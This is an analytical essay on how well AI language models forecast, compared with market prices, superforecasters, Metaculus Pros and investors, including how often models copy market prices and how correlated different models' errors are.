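Some models plainly copied the market price. In October 2025 the best model on market questions was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, even though newer models had entered. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Two good forecasters working separately could also produce highly correlated forecasts, but it is harder to explain that way why 26 of the model's 122 forecasts matched the price exactly, or why the median gap was only half a percentage point.

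The leading system in July 2026, the first AI to outrank the superforecasters on market questions, uses the price more selectively. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe an earlier version in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. That version searches for news, collects forecasts from several models, has another model combine them, and compares the result with the market price. If the two are far apart, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. This last step improved the earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01, so the leading system's score probably also depends partly on the market price.

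The superforecasters also had the market price. Their question set listed it, and some cited it in their written reasons, according to a reanalysis by the pseudonymous author Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*. The useful comparison is therefore how much information each forecaster added to the price.

Dominus worked out what a forecaster would score by adding nothing, and set the published scores beside it. These are the Brier Index scores on market questions in August 2026:

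| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Submits the price from the prompt unchanged | 70.93 |
| Submits the price on the due date | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters, July 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The second and third rows come from an experiment within the benchmark, in which the institute runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without it. Including the price improved the score in 29 of 30 runs. The models did little better without the price than someone who answered 50% to every question, and even with the price they did worse than someone who copied it.

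On average, these models' departures from the market price made their forecasts less accurate, so they would have done better by relying more on the consensus. This is close to the opposite of what critics of language models expect. However, these runs use simple prompts, mostly without a news search, so they are weak evidence about the more elaborate systems that teams enter.

Dominus also tested all 527 entrants that had at least 50 resolved market questions, including the superforecasters. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price, and none scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Before the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters appeared to beat the market, but Dominus estimates that chance alone would produce about two such results among so many entrants.

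Cassi's average gain on the price was 0.022 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters' was 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035). Dominus argues that these two should be tested without the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. Tested that way, both beat the price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. The argument holds for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out because it led the same leaderboard. The superforecasters' result is based on only 57 resolved questions from a single round.

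### How far to trust the reanalysis

Dominus is a pseudonym, so the analysis has to be judged by its method. The scoring rule matches the one that Bastani and colleagues describe, and the index formula is the institute's own. The arithmetic also matches the published score of 75.6. Subtracting the superforecasters' gain of 0.0173 from the market's average squared error of 0.0769 leaves 0.0596, and one minus the square root of that is 0.756.

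But the headline result is worded misleadingly. Dominus says that 442 forecasters did worse than the price they were handed. The test used the price on the due date, which none of them had been given. That price was ten days newer than the one in the prompt and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 instead of 0.084.

The models look somewhat better when compared with the price in the prompt. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 69 scored higher than a forecaster who submitted that price unchanged. Some of the 69 may have looked up a newer price, which would be enough to score 72.26, and only 34 entries scored above that. These counts don't allow for luck, so some entries may have beaten either score by chance.

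The reanalysis also explains a confusing change in the scores behind the parity dispute. In April 2026 Good Judgment reported that the superforecasters led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had dropped to 75.6, although their forecasts were two years old and could not have changed. Dominus attributes the drop to the institute's scoring formula, which adds the market's average error back to everyone's score. That average rose as new questions resolved, while the superforecasters' advantage over the market price stayed the same.

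Other work on the same benchmark is consistent with the main finding about simple prompts. In the July 2024 round, the market price had a better Brier score than all 130 combinations of model and prompt, according to *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026). Of the 15 combinations that came closest, 14 included the price in the prompt.

### Measuring what a forecast adds

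A model can score worse than the market and still add information to the market price. Suppose two events both happen. The market had given them 50% and 90%, for an average Brier score of 0.13, and a model had given them 80% and 40%, for a worse score of 0.20. A planner who averaged the two sources would have forecast 65% for each event and scored about 0.12. The model was more accurate on the first event, where the market was unsure, and averaging improved that forecast by more than it worsened the second.

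Vaticinus Research, whose authors develop forecasting systems, tested whether models add information to the market price. They predicted outcomes from the price alone, then from the price together with a model's forecast. They measured the improvement as the average gain in log-likelihood, which reflects how much more probability the combined prediction gave to what actually happened. Because fitting and testing on the same questions makes even a worthless forecast seem to help a little, they subtracted the improvement such a forecast would produce.

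Across 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, with about 371,000 resolved forecasts, adding a model's forecast to the market price typically raised the probability assigned to the actual outcome by about a tenth of a percent (an average gain of 0.0012). The gain did not grow as newer models arrived. For the superforecasters in the 2024 round, the increase was roughly 10% (a gain of 0.091).

The gap between those two numbers probably overstates the difference in insight. The study seems to have used the same price that appeared in the prompts. The superforecasters worked in the days after the institute recorded that price, so they could use news it did not yet reflect. Many of the model runs had no access to news. Dominus's comparison avoids this problem by using the price on the due date, and the superforecasters are still modestly ahead.

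In the study, the models' forecasts added almost nothing to the market price, whether or not the prompt included it. The average gain was 0.0028 with the price and 0.0008 without it. If seeing the price had suppressed useful information, the forecasts made without it should have added more. The models copied the price because they had little information to add, at least in these simple runs. Outside teams' systems, which could search and use tools, did slightly better at 0.0040, but that advantage almost disappears without their single best round.

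### The Federal Reserve test

It is hard to find information the market has missed about interest rate decisions, because traders stake a great deal of money on them. In July 2026 the Financial Times compared forecasts of US Federal Reserve decisions from an AI system, the market and superforecasters, going back to November 2024. It tried to keep the AI from using later information. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* summarizes the results, but the summary is not neutral because the company supplies the superforecasts.

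By that account, the AI was only as accurate as the market. It had looked up the market's forecasts itself. It wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for its forecast of the April 2026 meeting. Before the September 2025 meeting, it named two of them, the CME FedWatch Tool and Polymarket, as its starting points. The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet judge where the market was wrong.

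The superforecasters beat the market, according to Good Judgment. Their best-known call was in September 2025, when they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was for a time below 90%. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but this is weak evidence of skill. If the market price was, say, 92%, the call improved on the market's Brier score by 0.0064, and it would have been worse by about 0.15 if there had been no cut. The Federal Reserve also holds only eight scheduled meetings a year, so the whole comparison covers little more than a dozen decisions. But Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites an earlier Financial Times article that found the superforecasters 30% more accurate than futures markets on these decisions in 2024 and 2025.

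Good Judgment also gives an example of how following the market can go wrong. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung towards the view that the Federal Reserve would stop raising rates. The superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. A system that takes its forecast from market trackers would have followed the market. The company picked the example, but it clearly shows how a model could rely too much on the consensus and still match the market's accuracy on average.

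### Systems that may know something the market doesn't

The best evidence that a model can add information to the market price comes from *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system built at Bridgewater AIA Labs. Several AI agents search the news separately and each produce a forecast. A supervising agent then looks for disagreements between them and runs further searches to settle them. Because the models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, a final statistical step moves the result towards 0% or 100%.

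Alur and colleagues ran the system on ForecastBench's market questions from July 2024, with and without the price. They blocked the largest prediction market sites, so that it could not find the price by searching. The Brier scores were:

| | Price hidden | Price shown |
|---|---|---|
| No news search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| News search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The market price alone scored 0.096. The system did better than that with a news search and without the price, so copying the price can't explain its result. Adding the price improved its score further, so its forecasts and the price seem to have reflected partly different information.

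This test covered only 76 questions. The researchers ran the system after the events and had to hide later news from it, but they estimate that about 1.65% of search results still contained some. The market price was also several days old by the time forecasts were due, so fresher news may account for part of the system's advantage. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of several such studies, does not accept results like these as proof that any AI is as good as a superforecaster, and calls for live tournaments.

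The system did less well on a harder set of 1,610 questions, drawn from 322 busy prediction markets on politics, economics and technology, scoring 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111. Combining the two forecasts still beat the market alone, so a weaker forecaster may add useful information even where trading is heavy. But a combination can also win by correcting a regular bias in the price, such as too much caution, without adding any new knowledge of the events.

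A second system appears to offer stronger support. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) presents the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), which keeps a running summary of the evidence and updates its probability after every search. On 400 past ForecastBench questions, BLF beat a baseline that uses no language model by a statistically significant 3.4 points on the Brier Index. The baseline submits the market price for market questions and a base rate for dataset questions.

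However, BLF had the market price in its prompt, and most of its improvement came from the dataset questions, which have no market price and where it gained 4.5 points over the base rates. On market questions it gained 2.3 points, which was not significant, and the results of the test's two rounds differed, with a loss of 0.1 points in one and a gain of 5.1 in the other. BLF may add information to the market price, but this test is too small to show it.

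Models may be more likely to add information when the market price is uncertain. TimeSeek, another test against prediction markets, found that models did best against uncertain prices. Dominus found the same pattern on ForecastBench, where entrants did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%.

That pattern is weaker evidence of insight than it sounds. A model that answered 50% to every question would match the market when the price was 50%, but would score about 0.20 worse per question on average when the price was 5% and correct. It would therefore seem to do best against uncertain markets without knowing anything. About half of ForecastBench's market questions also have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, and on those a model that hedges has more chances to lose than to gain.

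### Why copying makes sense, and what it costs the user

For a forecaster who wants a good score, staying close to the price is often the right policy. Suppose the price and the model's own estimate both scatter around the real chance, with no tendency to be too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. If the variance of the price's errors is a and the variance of the model's is b, the most accurate mixture gives the model's estimate a weight of

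a / (a + b)

If the model's error variance is nine times the market's, the model's estimate should get 10% of the weight. With a price of 70% and an estimate of 40%, the best forecast is 67%. This looks almost like copying the market, but its error variance is 10% lower than that of the price alone. If the model and the traders rely on the same news, their errors will tend to coincide, and the model's estimate should usually get even less weight.

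So a forecast near the market price doesn't prove that a model relies on the price too heavily. The models in ForecastBench's simple runs would have been more accurate if their forecasts had been even closer to the price. But AIA Forecaster's forecasts contained information that the price did not, and copying the price would have lost it.

A model that finds a prediction market's price and repeats it is useful only to a manager who hasn't already seen the price. A manager who has seen it may even end up worse off by mistaking the model's answer for a second opinion. Suppose this manager starts at even odds, then treats the market's 70% and the model's 70% as independent pieces of evidence. The odds in favour become 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84%. The extra 14 points are unjustified because the model only repeated the market price. A model can therefore entrench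 a consensus even if it is as accurate as the market.

Most questions that organizations care about, such as whether a particular port will lose traffic, have no market price for a model to copy. Runs in which the model wasn't given a price are a better guide to these questions, but their results differ. ForecastBench's simple prompts did hardly better than answering 50% every time, while AIA Forecaster, with a good news search, beat the market on a small set of past questions.

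## How models compare with experts whose forecasts they cannot see

Entrants to ForecastBench receive the market price with each market question, so part of a good score may come from the price. A stricter test compares models with experts whose forecasts the models can't see, so a model that does as well as the experts can't have copied them.

A model that cannot see the experts' forecasts could still copy someone else's. In the Federal Reserve test, the AI looked up the market's forecasts itself, and it could also have found forecasts in newspaper columns and bank outlooks. Hiding the experts' forecasts therefore works best on questions that nobody else has publicly forecast.

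Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, made it harder for models to find existing forecasts by giving them about 30 short news summaries per question instead of a search engine, though a summary might still mention betting odds. The 464 questions came from the second half of 2024. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135 on the main set of 334 questions, but the models still did significantly worse than a group of experts. Newer models have since done much better in live tournaments.

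### The FutureEval tournaments

Since 2024, Metaculus has run a series of tournaments, now called FutureEval, for bots, programs that research a question and submit a forecast without human help. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions (Wilson 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). Some questions were yes-or-no, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. Others required a number, such as the average US gasoline price in April, or a choice between several options.

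Ten Pro forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their accuracy and clear reasoning, answered 99 of these questions in a private tournament. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots submitted theirs in the last 90 minutes. Neither group could see the other's forecasts.

Bots still have some ways to copy forecasts. They can search the web, and some of the questions also appear on Metaculus's main site, where the public forecasts them. Bots may also be able to copy one another. *Programming Prescience* (2026), an interview study of 15 bot builders, describes a similar tournament in which bots post their forecasts and reasoning where other entrants can read them. Models can also influence the experts, because Pros use language models too, as Metaculus (2026) notes in *AI forecasting in 2026*. If the Pros adopted some of the models' views,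 the two groups' forecasts would move closer together even if the bots had not improved.

To compare the sides, Metaculus combines each into a team. The bot team consists of the ten bots with the best total scores on questions that the Pros did not answer, so no bot can qualify by being lucky on the questions that count. (Larger teams did worse.) On a yes-or-no question, a team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. Multiple-choice forecasts also use medians, scaled to add up to 100%, while numeric forecasts average the members' probability distributions. The bot team's score on a question is

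100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that actually happened. Zero means that the teams did equally well. If the bots gave 40% to an event, the Pros gave it 50%, and it happened, the bots score −22. If it didn't happen, they score +18. When the real chance is even, this error costs the bots an average of two points.

### From a clear defeat to a near tie

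The last column below converts each average score into percentage points. It shows how far from 50% the bots' forecasts would have to be to get that score on questions where the true probability was 50% and the Pros forecast 50%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Equivalent error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 22 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 20 |
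| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 27 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 29 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 8 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.6 to 6.1 | 4 |

The bots made no clear progress against the Pros for four seasons, then closed most of the gap within a year. The intervals for spring 2025 and spring 2026 do not overlap, so luck is unlikely to explain the change.

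The further gain in summer 2026 could easily be luck. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.784 for the change since spring and 0.935 for the Pros' remaining lead. The summer interval in the table is estimated from the second p-value. It is wider than the spring interval, so the summer result leaves more room for a real difference in either direction, even though the score is closer to zero. At the low end of the interval, the bots' forecasts would still be clearly worse than the Pros'.

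Individual Pros also remain hard to beat. In summer, four of the ten finished above every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Bots have done well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete directly with the public. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading the summer Cup on August 20 and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that enters such systems. The Cup is also a weaker test of independence, because Metaculus usually reveals the crowd's forecast before a question closes.

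The bots and the Pros can nearly tie on average while giving different forecasts. In spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, they often won by more. This could happen if the Pros gave more extreme forecasts. Suppose some events each have a 90% chance, and the bots say 90% while the Pros say 95%. The Pros would win nine times out of ten by about 5 points and lose the tenth time by about 69, so they would finish behind despite winning most of the questions.

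The results also differ by type of question:

| Question type | April–June 2025 | Spring 2026 | Questions in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | −14.8 | −2.51 | 63 |
| Multiple-choice | −32.9 | −5.02 | 9 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | 3.47 | 27 |

Metaculus warns against reading much into such small samples and gives no interval for the numeric result, so the result doesn't establish that bots are now better than experts on numeric questions. The rules may also favor bots on these questions. The system rejects the very worst numeric forecasts instead of scoring them. When a quantity comes only in whole numbers, some bots put all their probability on whole numbers, which is tedious to do by hand on the website. Metaculus changes the question format when it notices this.

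### An instruction to favour the status quo

Metaculus also enters 65 bots of its own, which use different language models or search tools but nearly all share one prompt. For yes-or-no questions, the prompt describes the model as a professional forecaster at a job interview. The model must write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, and one scenario for each answer. The prompt also states that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because "the world changes slowly most of the time".

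This advice is sensible on these questions, even though it is a clear example of a built-in preference for the expected future. In spring 2026, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No, about the same share as on Metaculus's main site, and No often means that nothing changed. Metaculus also found that 40% of its top 15 prize-winners in fall 2025 reported calculating base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half of winners. That finding is only suggestive, because bot makers described their own methods and the survey asked about many methods.

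Using a base rate is different from favouring the status quo. A base rate is a specific number, whereas "extra weight" on the status quo has no stated size, and a model that has already used the base rate may count it twice. Suppose that change happens in 10% of comparable cases, and that today's news is four times as likely if change is coming as if it isn't. The odds of change rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. If the model then applies the base rate again, its forecast falls to about 5%, which is lower than the original 10% even though the news was good evidence of change.

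The status quo also doesn't always match the official future. The port's official future is five years of growth, so a model that gave extra weight to today's traffic would weaken the case for the new terminal. The two did match at Shell in 1972, when oil was cheap and was officially expected to stay cheap.

Researchers could test the instruction by giving the same model the same questions and news, with and without it. They should then check the instructed model's calibration, for instance on all the cases in which it gave change a 10% chance. If change followed 20% of the time, the model leans too far towards the status quo. A hundred such cases would usually be enough to tell 10% from 20%. Comparing the two versions only on questions where change happened would almost certainly favour the one without the instruction, even if the instruction were sound. The researchers should also repeat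 the calibration check for longer deadlines, and for questions where the news already suggested a break from the status quo.

The tournament results can't settle this, because nearly all of Metaculus's own bots include the sentence and none of them was on the bot team that almost tied with the Pros in spring 2026. Earlier versions did very well against other bots, and one finished first in early 2025, so the sentence evidently doesn't prevent good scores on short questions.

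Metaculus tuned a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to bring the model's forecasts closer to those of the Metaculus crowd. The tuned prompt beat the original when judged against the crowd's forecasts. But in the live fall 2025 tournament, which scored forecasts against actual outcomes, it averaged 2.76 points per question, while the original averaged 4.71. So a prompt that brought the model closer to the consensus seems to have made it less accurate. Metaculus lists several possible reasons, including out-of-date crowd forecasts, but has not tested them.

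### Picking winners on Kickstarter

FutureEval questions are mostly about public events. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested a task closer to a business decision. They asked which of 30 US technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. All 30 launched after the models' training data ended, and the researchers registered every forecast before the outcomes were known.

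A language model summarized each project in about 500 words, leaving out the project's name and the money raised so far. Each tested model compared every pair of projects in both orders (30 × 29 = 870 comparisons), and its ranking came from counting each project's wins. A group of 346 managers worked through the same comparisons, about three each. Three investors with MBA training also ranked all 30 projects on camera, without AI or a search engine. Unlike in FutureEval, the models had almost nothing to copy, because the summaries made the projects hard to find online and the models saw no human forecasts.

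In the results below, a rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no better than guessing. The last column compares how much money a judge's top five picks raised with how much the five most successful projects raised.

| Judge | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
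| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |

OpenAI's main GPT-5 models had correlations of 0.67 to 0.71, slightly below Gemini's. Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's produced a worse ranking than Gemini's alone, with a correlation of 0.67.

The models' lead over the managers is convincing (p = 0.001), but their lead over the best investor is less so (p = 0.063). Gemini was the best of about 20 models, so luck probably raised its score. Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 more projects, this time without human participants. The strongest models again did well, with somewhat lower correlations.

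The human forecasters weren't especially strong. The managers came from an online recruitment service, and the investors were current or recent MBA students, although they had substantial professional experience. Everyone worked from text, so the human forecasters couldn't see the pictures that real backers see.

Although the managers ranked the projects poorly overall, their top five picks captured 85% of the available money, about as much as the leading models' picks. An investor might care most about this measure, but the result depends heavily on a few projects. The most successful one raised $481,926, about 41% of the total for the top five, so a judge who missed it could not do well.

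Felin and Holweg would expect a system trained on existing text to struggle with new ventures. The Kickstarter result counts against a broad version of that claim, since the projects were new to the models. But the outcome measured popularity, and a model that had learned mainstream taste would be well placed to predict what thousands of backers would pay for. The same knowledge might mislead it about a product that people learn to want only later. Csaszar and colleagues suggest that Kickstarter may suit pattern-based prediction better than a new business model in an emerging industry would.

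### From three months to five years

All of these tests use short horizons. The spring 2026 FutureEval questions resolved between January and May, Lu reports an average of 38 days between forecast and outcome, and Kickstarter campaigns last a few weeks. Tournaments need short horizons to produce results while the models are still in use, but as a result, good scores mostly reflect skill at judging whether a process already under way will reach some point by a deadline.

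Someone also has to think of each question and write rules for settling it. An official future often goes unstated, so the assumption that most needs testing may never become a question. Good Judgment argues that, unlike many benchmark questions, its clients' questions involve new geopolitical scenarios and emerging risks on which data are sparse. Typical FutureEval questions do cover topics such as Tesla's quarterly deliveries, but there are exceptions, including one on whether the AI company Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026. The answer was yes.

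A small error over three months can also become a large one over five years. Suppose that a major break in an industry has a 3% chance of happening in any quarter. Over 20 quarters, the chance of at least one break is

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

In a tournament, a model that puts the quarterly chance at 1% would lose an average of only about 1.3 points per question to Pros who correctly said 3%. That is the size of the gap in spring 2026 and well within the margin of error. Over five years, though, 1% a quarter implies an 18% chance, while 3% implies 46%. A board may build the terminal if it sees 18% but look for a site it can expand in stages if it sees 46%. Advice to favour the status quo carries the same danger, since an adjustment that suits a three-month question can be far too strong for a five-year one.

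A model could also exaggerate the quarterly risk, which would make long-term plans look more fragile than they are. A short tournament might miss that error too.

Strategy also depends on how competitors react and how well a firm carries out its plans, which these tests leave out. A rival port may cut its fees when it hears about the new terminal, whereas Kickstarter backers do not respond to a judge's ranking. Whether the terminal pays off will depend partly on how well the port builds and runs it. Csaszar and colleagues say future tests should cover both factors, among others.

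The short-term results are still useful to a planner who can break a long-term assumption into shorter-term questions. The port could ask each quarter whether its largest customer will renew its contract, or whether the rival will order new cranes by June. Models now seem about as good as strong human forecasters over periods this short, at least when news is available. Someone still has to choose the right questions and decide how many bad signs should stop the project.

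No comparable record exists for the five-year forecast. Researchers could ask today's models and experts the same questions about 2031, but by the time they could score the answers, hardly anyone would still be using those models.

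## Whether different models make the same mistakes

A director who doubts a model's five-year forecast might check it against two other models, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. If all three make the same mistake, averaging their forecasts won't remove it, and their agreement will make it look well supported.

### How many independent forecasters three models are worth

*Error correlation* is how far two forecasters' errors move together across questions, from −1 to 1. Suppose that n forecasters have errors that average zero, each with variance s², and that every pair has an error correlation of r. The error of their average then has the variance

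s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With independent forecasters, r is zero and the variance is s²/n. A correlated group therefore does only as well as a smaller independent one, a point that Clemen and Winkler (1985) made in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. The size of that smaller group is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Error correlation | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | No limit on forecasters |
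|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.30 |

The formula misses any constant bias the models share. If three models always put the chance of "Yes" 10 points too high, averaging their forecasts won't remove the error, but r stays the same because a correlation only measures how errors vary around their own average.

### Three models and 568 questions

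The correlation of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model saw the question and some background, and had to reply with a single number, without searching the web or writing out its reasoning. Spiro defined error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). Errors had a correlation of 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, and about 0.75 between each of them and Gemini.

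Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise" and puts their effective number at about 1.3. But the formula gives 1.18 for three models, and 1.3 is the upper limit for any number of models.

All three models overstated the chance of "Yes", Claude by 7 points on average, GPT-4o by 12 and Gemini by 14. "Yes" usually means that something changed, so this counts against the idea that models simply favour the status quo. But the models may only have been hedging by keeping their answers close to 50%. About two-thirds of Metaculus questions resolve "No", so a forecaster who always answered 50% would overstate "Yes" by about 17 points.

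These are old models, and they may have learned some of the outcomes in training. Spiro removed 154 questions on which all three models were right and more than 95% sure, and the average correlation barely moved, to 0.78. This filter is crude, because it keeps any outcome that only one or two models had learned and throws out questions that were merely easy. (Spiro's other two studies ask whether human forecasters have picked up the models' errors.)

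### What a correlation of 0.77 measures

The larger problem is that every error contains the outcome, which is the same for all forecasters. Suppose two people forecast flips of a fair coin. Each answers 50% plus some noise of their own, with a standard deviation of 10 points. They have no bias in common, but the outcome, with a variance of 0.25, enters both errors. The noise adds only 0.01 to each, so their error correlation is

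0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) ≈ 0.96

By the formula, three such forecasters are equivalent to only 1.03 independent ones. This is correct for total squared error, which averaging hardly reduces because nearly all of it comes from the randomness of the coin flip. But averaging removes two-thirds of the variance of the forecasters' noise, which is the only part of the error that comes from their own mistakes.

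Two people who picked probabilities between 0 and 100% at random would still have an error correlation of 0.75 on these flips, almost the same as Spiro found for the models. The measure also makes good forecasters look more alike than bad ones, because they add less noise and so more of their error comes from luck.

The Metaculus crowd's Brier score on the same questions, 0.084, is a rough estimate of how much of the models' error was luck. The variance of the models' errors was about 0.16. If 0.084 of that was luck and the rest was unrelated between models, their errors would have had a correlation of about 0.5. The actual correlation was 0.77, so on this estimate the remaining errors also had a correlation of about 0.5, which would be a substantial shared mistake.

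However, the crowd could follow the news until a question closed, and the models couldn't. If the best possible forecast without that news would have scored 0.12, the shared outcome alone would produce a correlation of about 0.74. These data can't show whether the models had a common bias or just lacked the same information.

Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between members of human crowds, citing a 2014 psychology paper. An early draft of that paper, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012), uses people's estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, along with economists' forecasts of US indicators. These are estimates of numbers, not probabilities of a yes-or-no event, and some of the numbers, such as the distance between two cities, don't depend on chance. The comparison is unfair because the errors of even random guesses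 about a coin flip have a correlation of 0.75.

For a fair comparison, individual people and models would have to answer the same questions at the same time, with the same news. Researchers could then compare the covariance of two models' errors with that of two people's errors. The shared outcome adds the same amount to every pair's covariance, so a higher covariance for the models would come from mistakes and not from luck.

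### Shared errors when the answer is known

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested factual claims and removed the effect of the shared outcome by measuring errors only on false statements. Across 15 open models, the average correlation between two models' errors in their text answers was 0.25, far below 0.77. Both models in a pair still accepted about 13% of the false statements.

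They also trained simple classifiers to read a verdict from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. This hardly affected how often both were fooled, which fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type it rose slightly. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, the share that both accept is

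p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of r = 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2%, while keeping r at 0.36 but using models that each accept only 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Choosing more accurate models can therefore reduce shared errors more than choosing models whose errors are less correlated.

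It may be hard to find models that are both accurate and independent, though. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the two models picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

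Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, because test writers include wrong answers that look right, and people fall for those too. An error in the answer key would also make two good models appear to make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found similar results when 20 models rated job applicants, but they subtracted the same human rating from every model's rating, which brings back the shared-outcome problem.

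Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that accurate models agree more often simply by being right. They measured

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. Among 130 models, this score rose with accuracy, even though they compared each model only with similarly accurate ones from other developers. Models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty does not explain much of the trend. It was stronger among models that developers had trained to follow instructions. This fits the idea that post-training narrows answers, but doesn't prove it.

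In a later test with newer models, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared nine models from seven families with people on the same items. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Together they got 72.0% right, against 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

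Kohli also shuffled each model's errors among items that people had found about equally hard. The correlation fell to 0.06, so most of the original correlation did not come from some items being hard for everyone. Across three sets of items, the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 votes, while ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8. But Kohli simulated the ten people by drawing from the 100 people's answers, and the answer key was the majority answer of those same 100, so any mistake that most of them made counted as correct.

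Pairwise correlations, even when measured accurately, can't show how often all the models fail at once. If three models are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two of them, all three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% that their pairwise correlations implied. A faulty answer key could account for some of those, and 17 is a small number, but the result is a reason not to treat a low correlation as protection from a common failure.

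### Combining forecasts

The gain from averaging forecasts equals their variance, so it is small when models agree. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 soccer matches. Their probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win had an average correlation of 0.94, and averaging them improved on the typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047. Individual scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546 (they are high because each match has three possible outcomes), so the gain was under 1%. This agreement doesn't show that the models made the same mistakes, because seven good forecasters who had studied the same teams should also mostly agree.

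*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports what looks like an extreme case. From February to November 2026, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek gave daily calls on 24 large US stocks, mostly in technology. When all three made a call on the same stock, all three calls were Buy 97% of the time in calm markets and 96% after the market had fallen. Zhang calculates an error correlation of 0.96 and an effective number of 1.03, the same figures as for the coin forecasters.

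The agreement explains nearly all of that correlation, since identical calls are right or wrong together. Zhang also leaves out Holds, so the comparison misses cases where a model disagreed by rating a stock Hold. Sell made up 28% of all DeepSeek's calls and 2% of Claude's. Still, the models kept recommending the same stocks after a fall, which is close to what critics mean by an official future. Their unanimous Buys were right 7 to 9 percentage points more often than the stocks rose in general, so the shared view wasn't simply a mistake.

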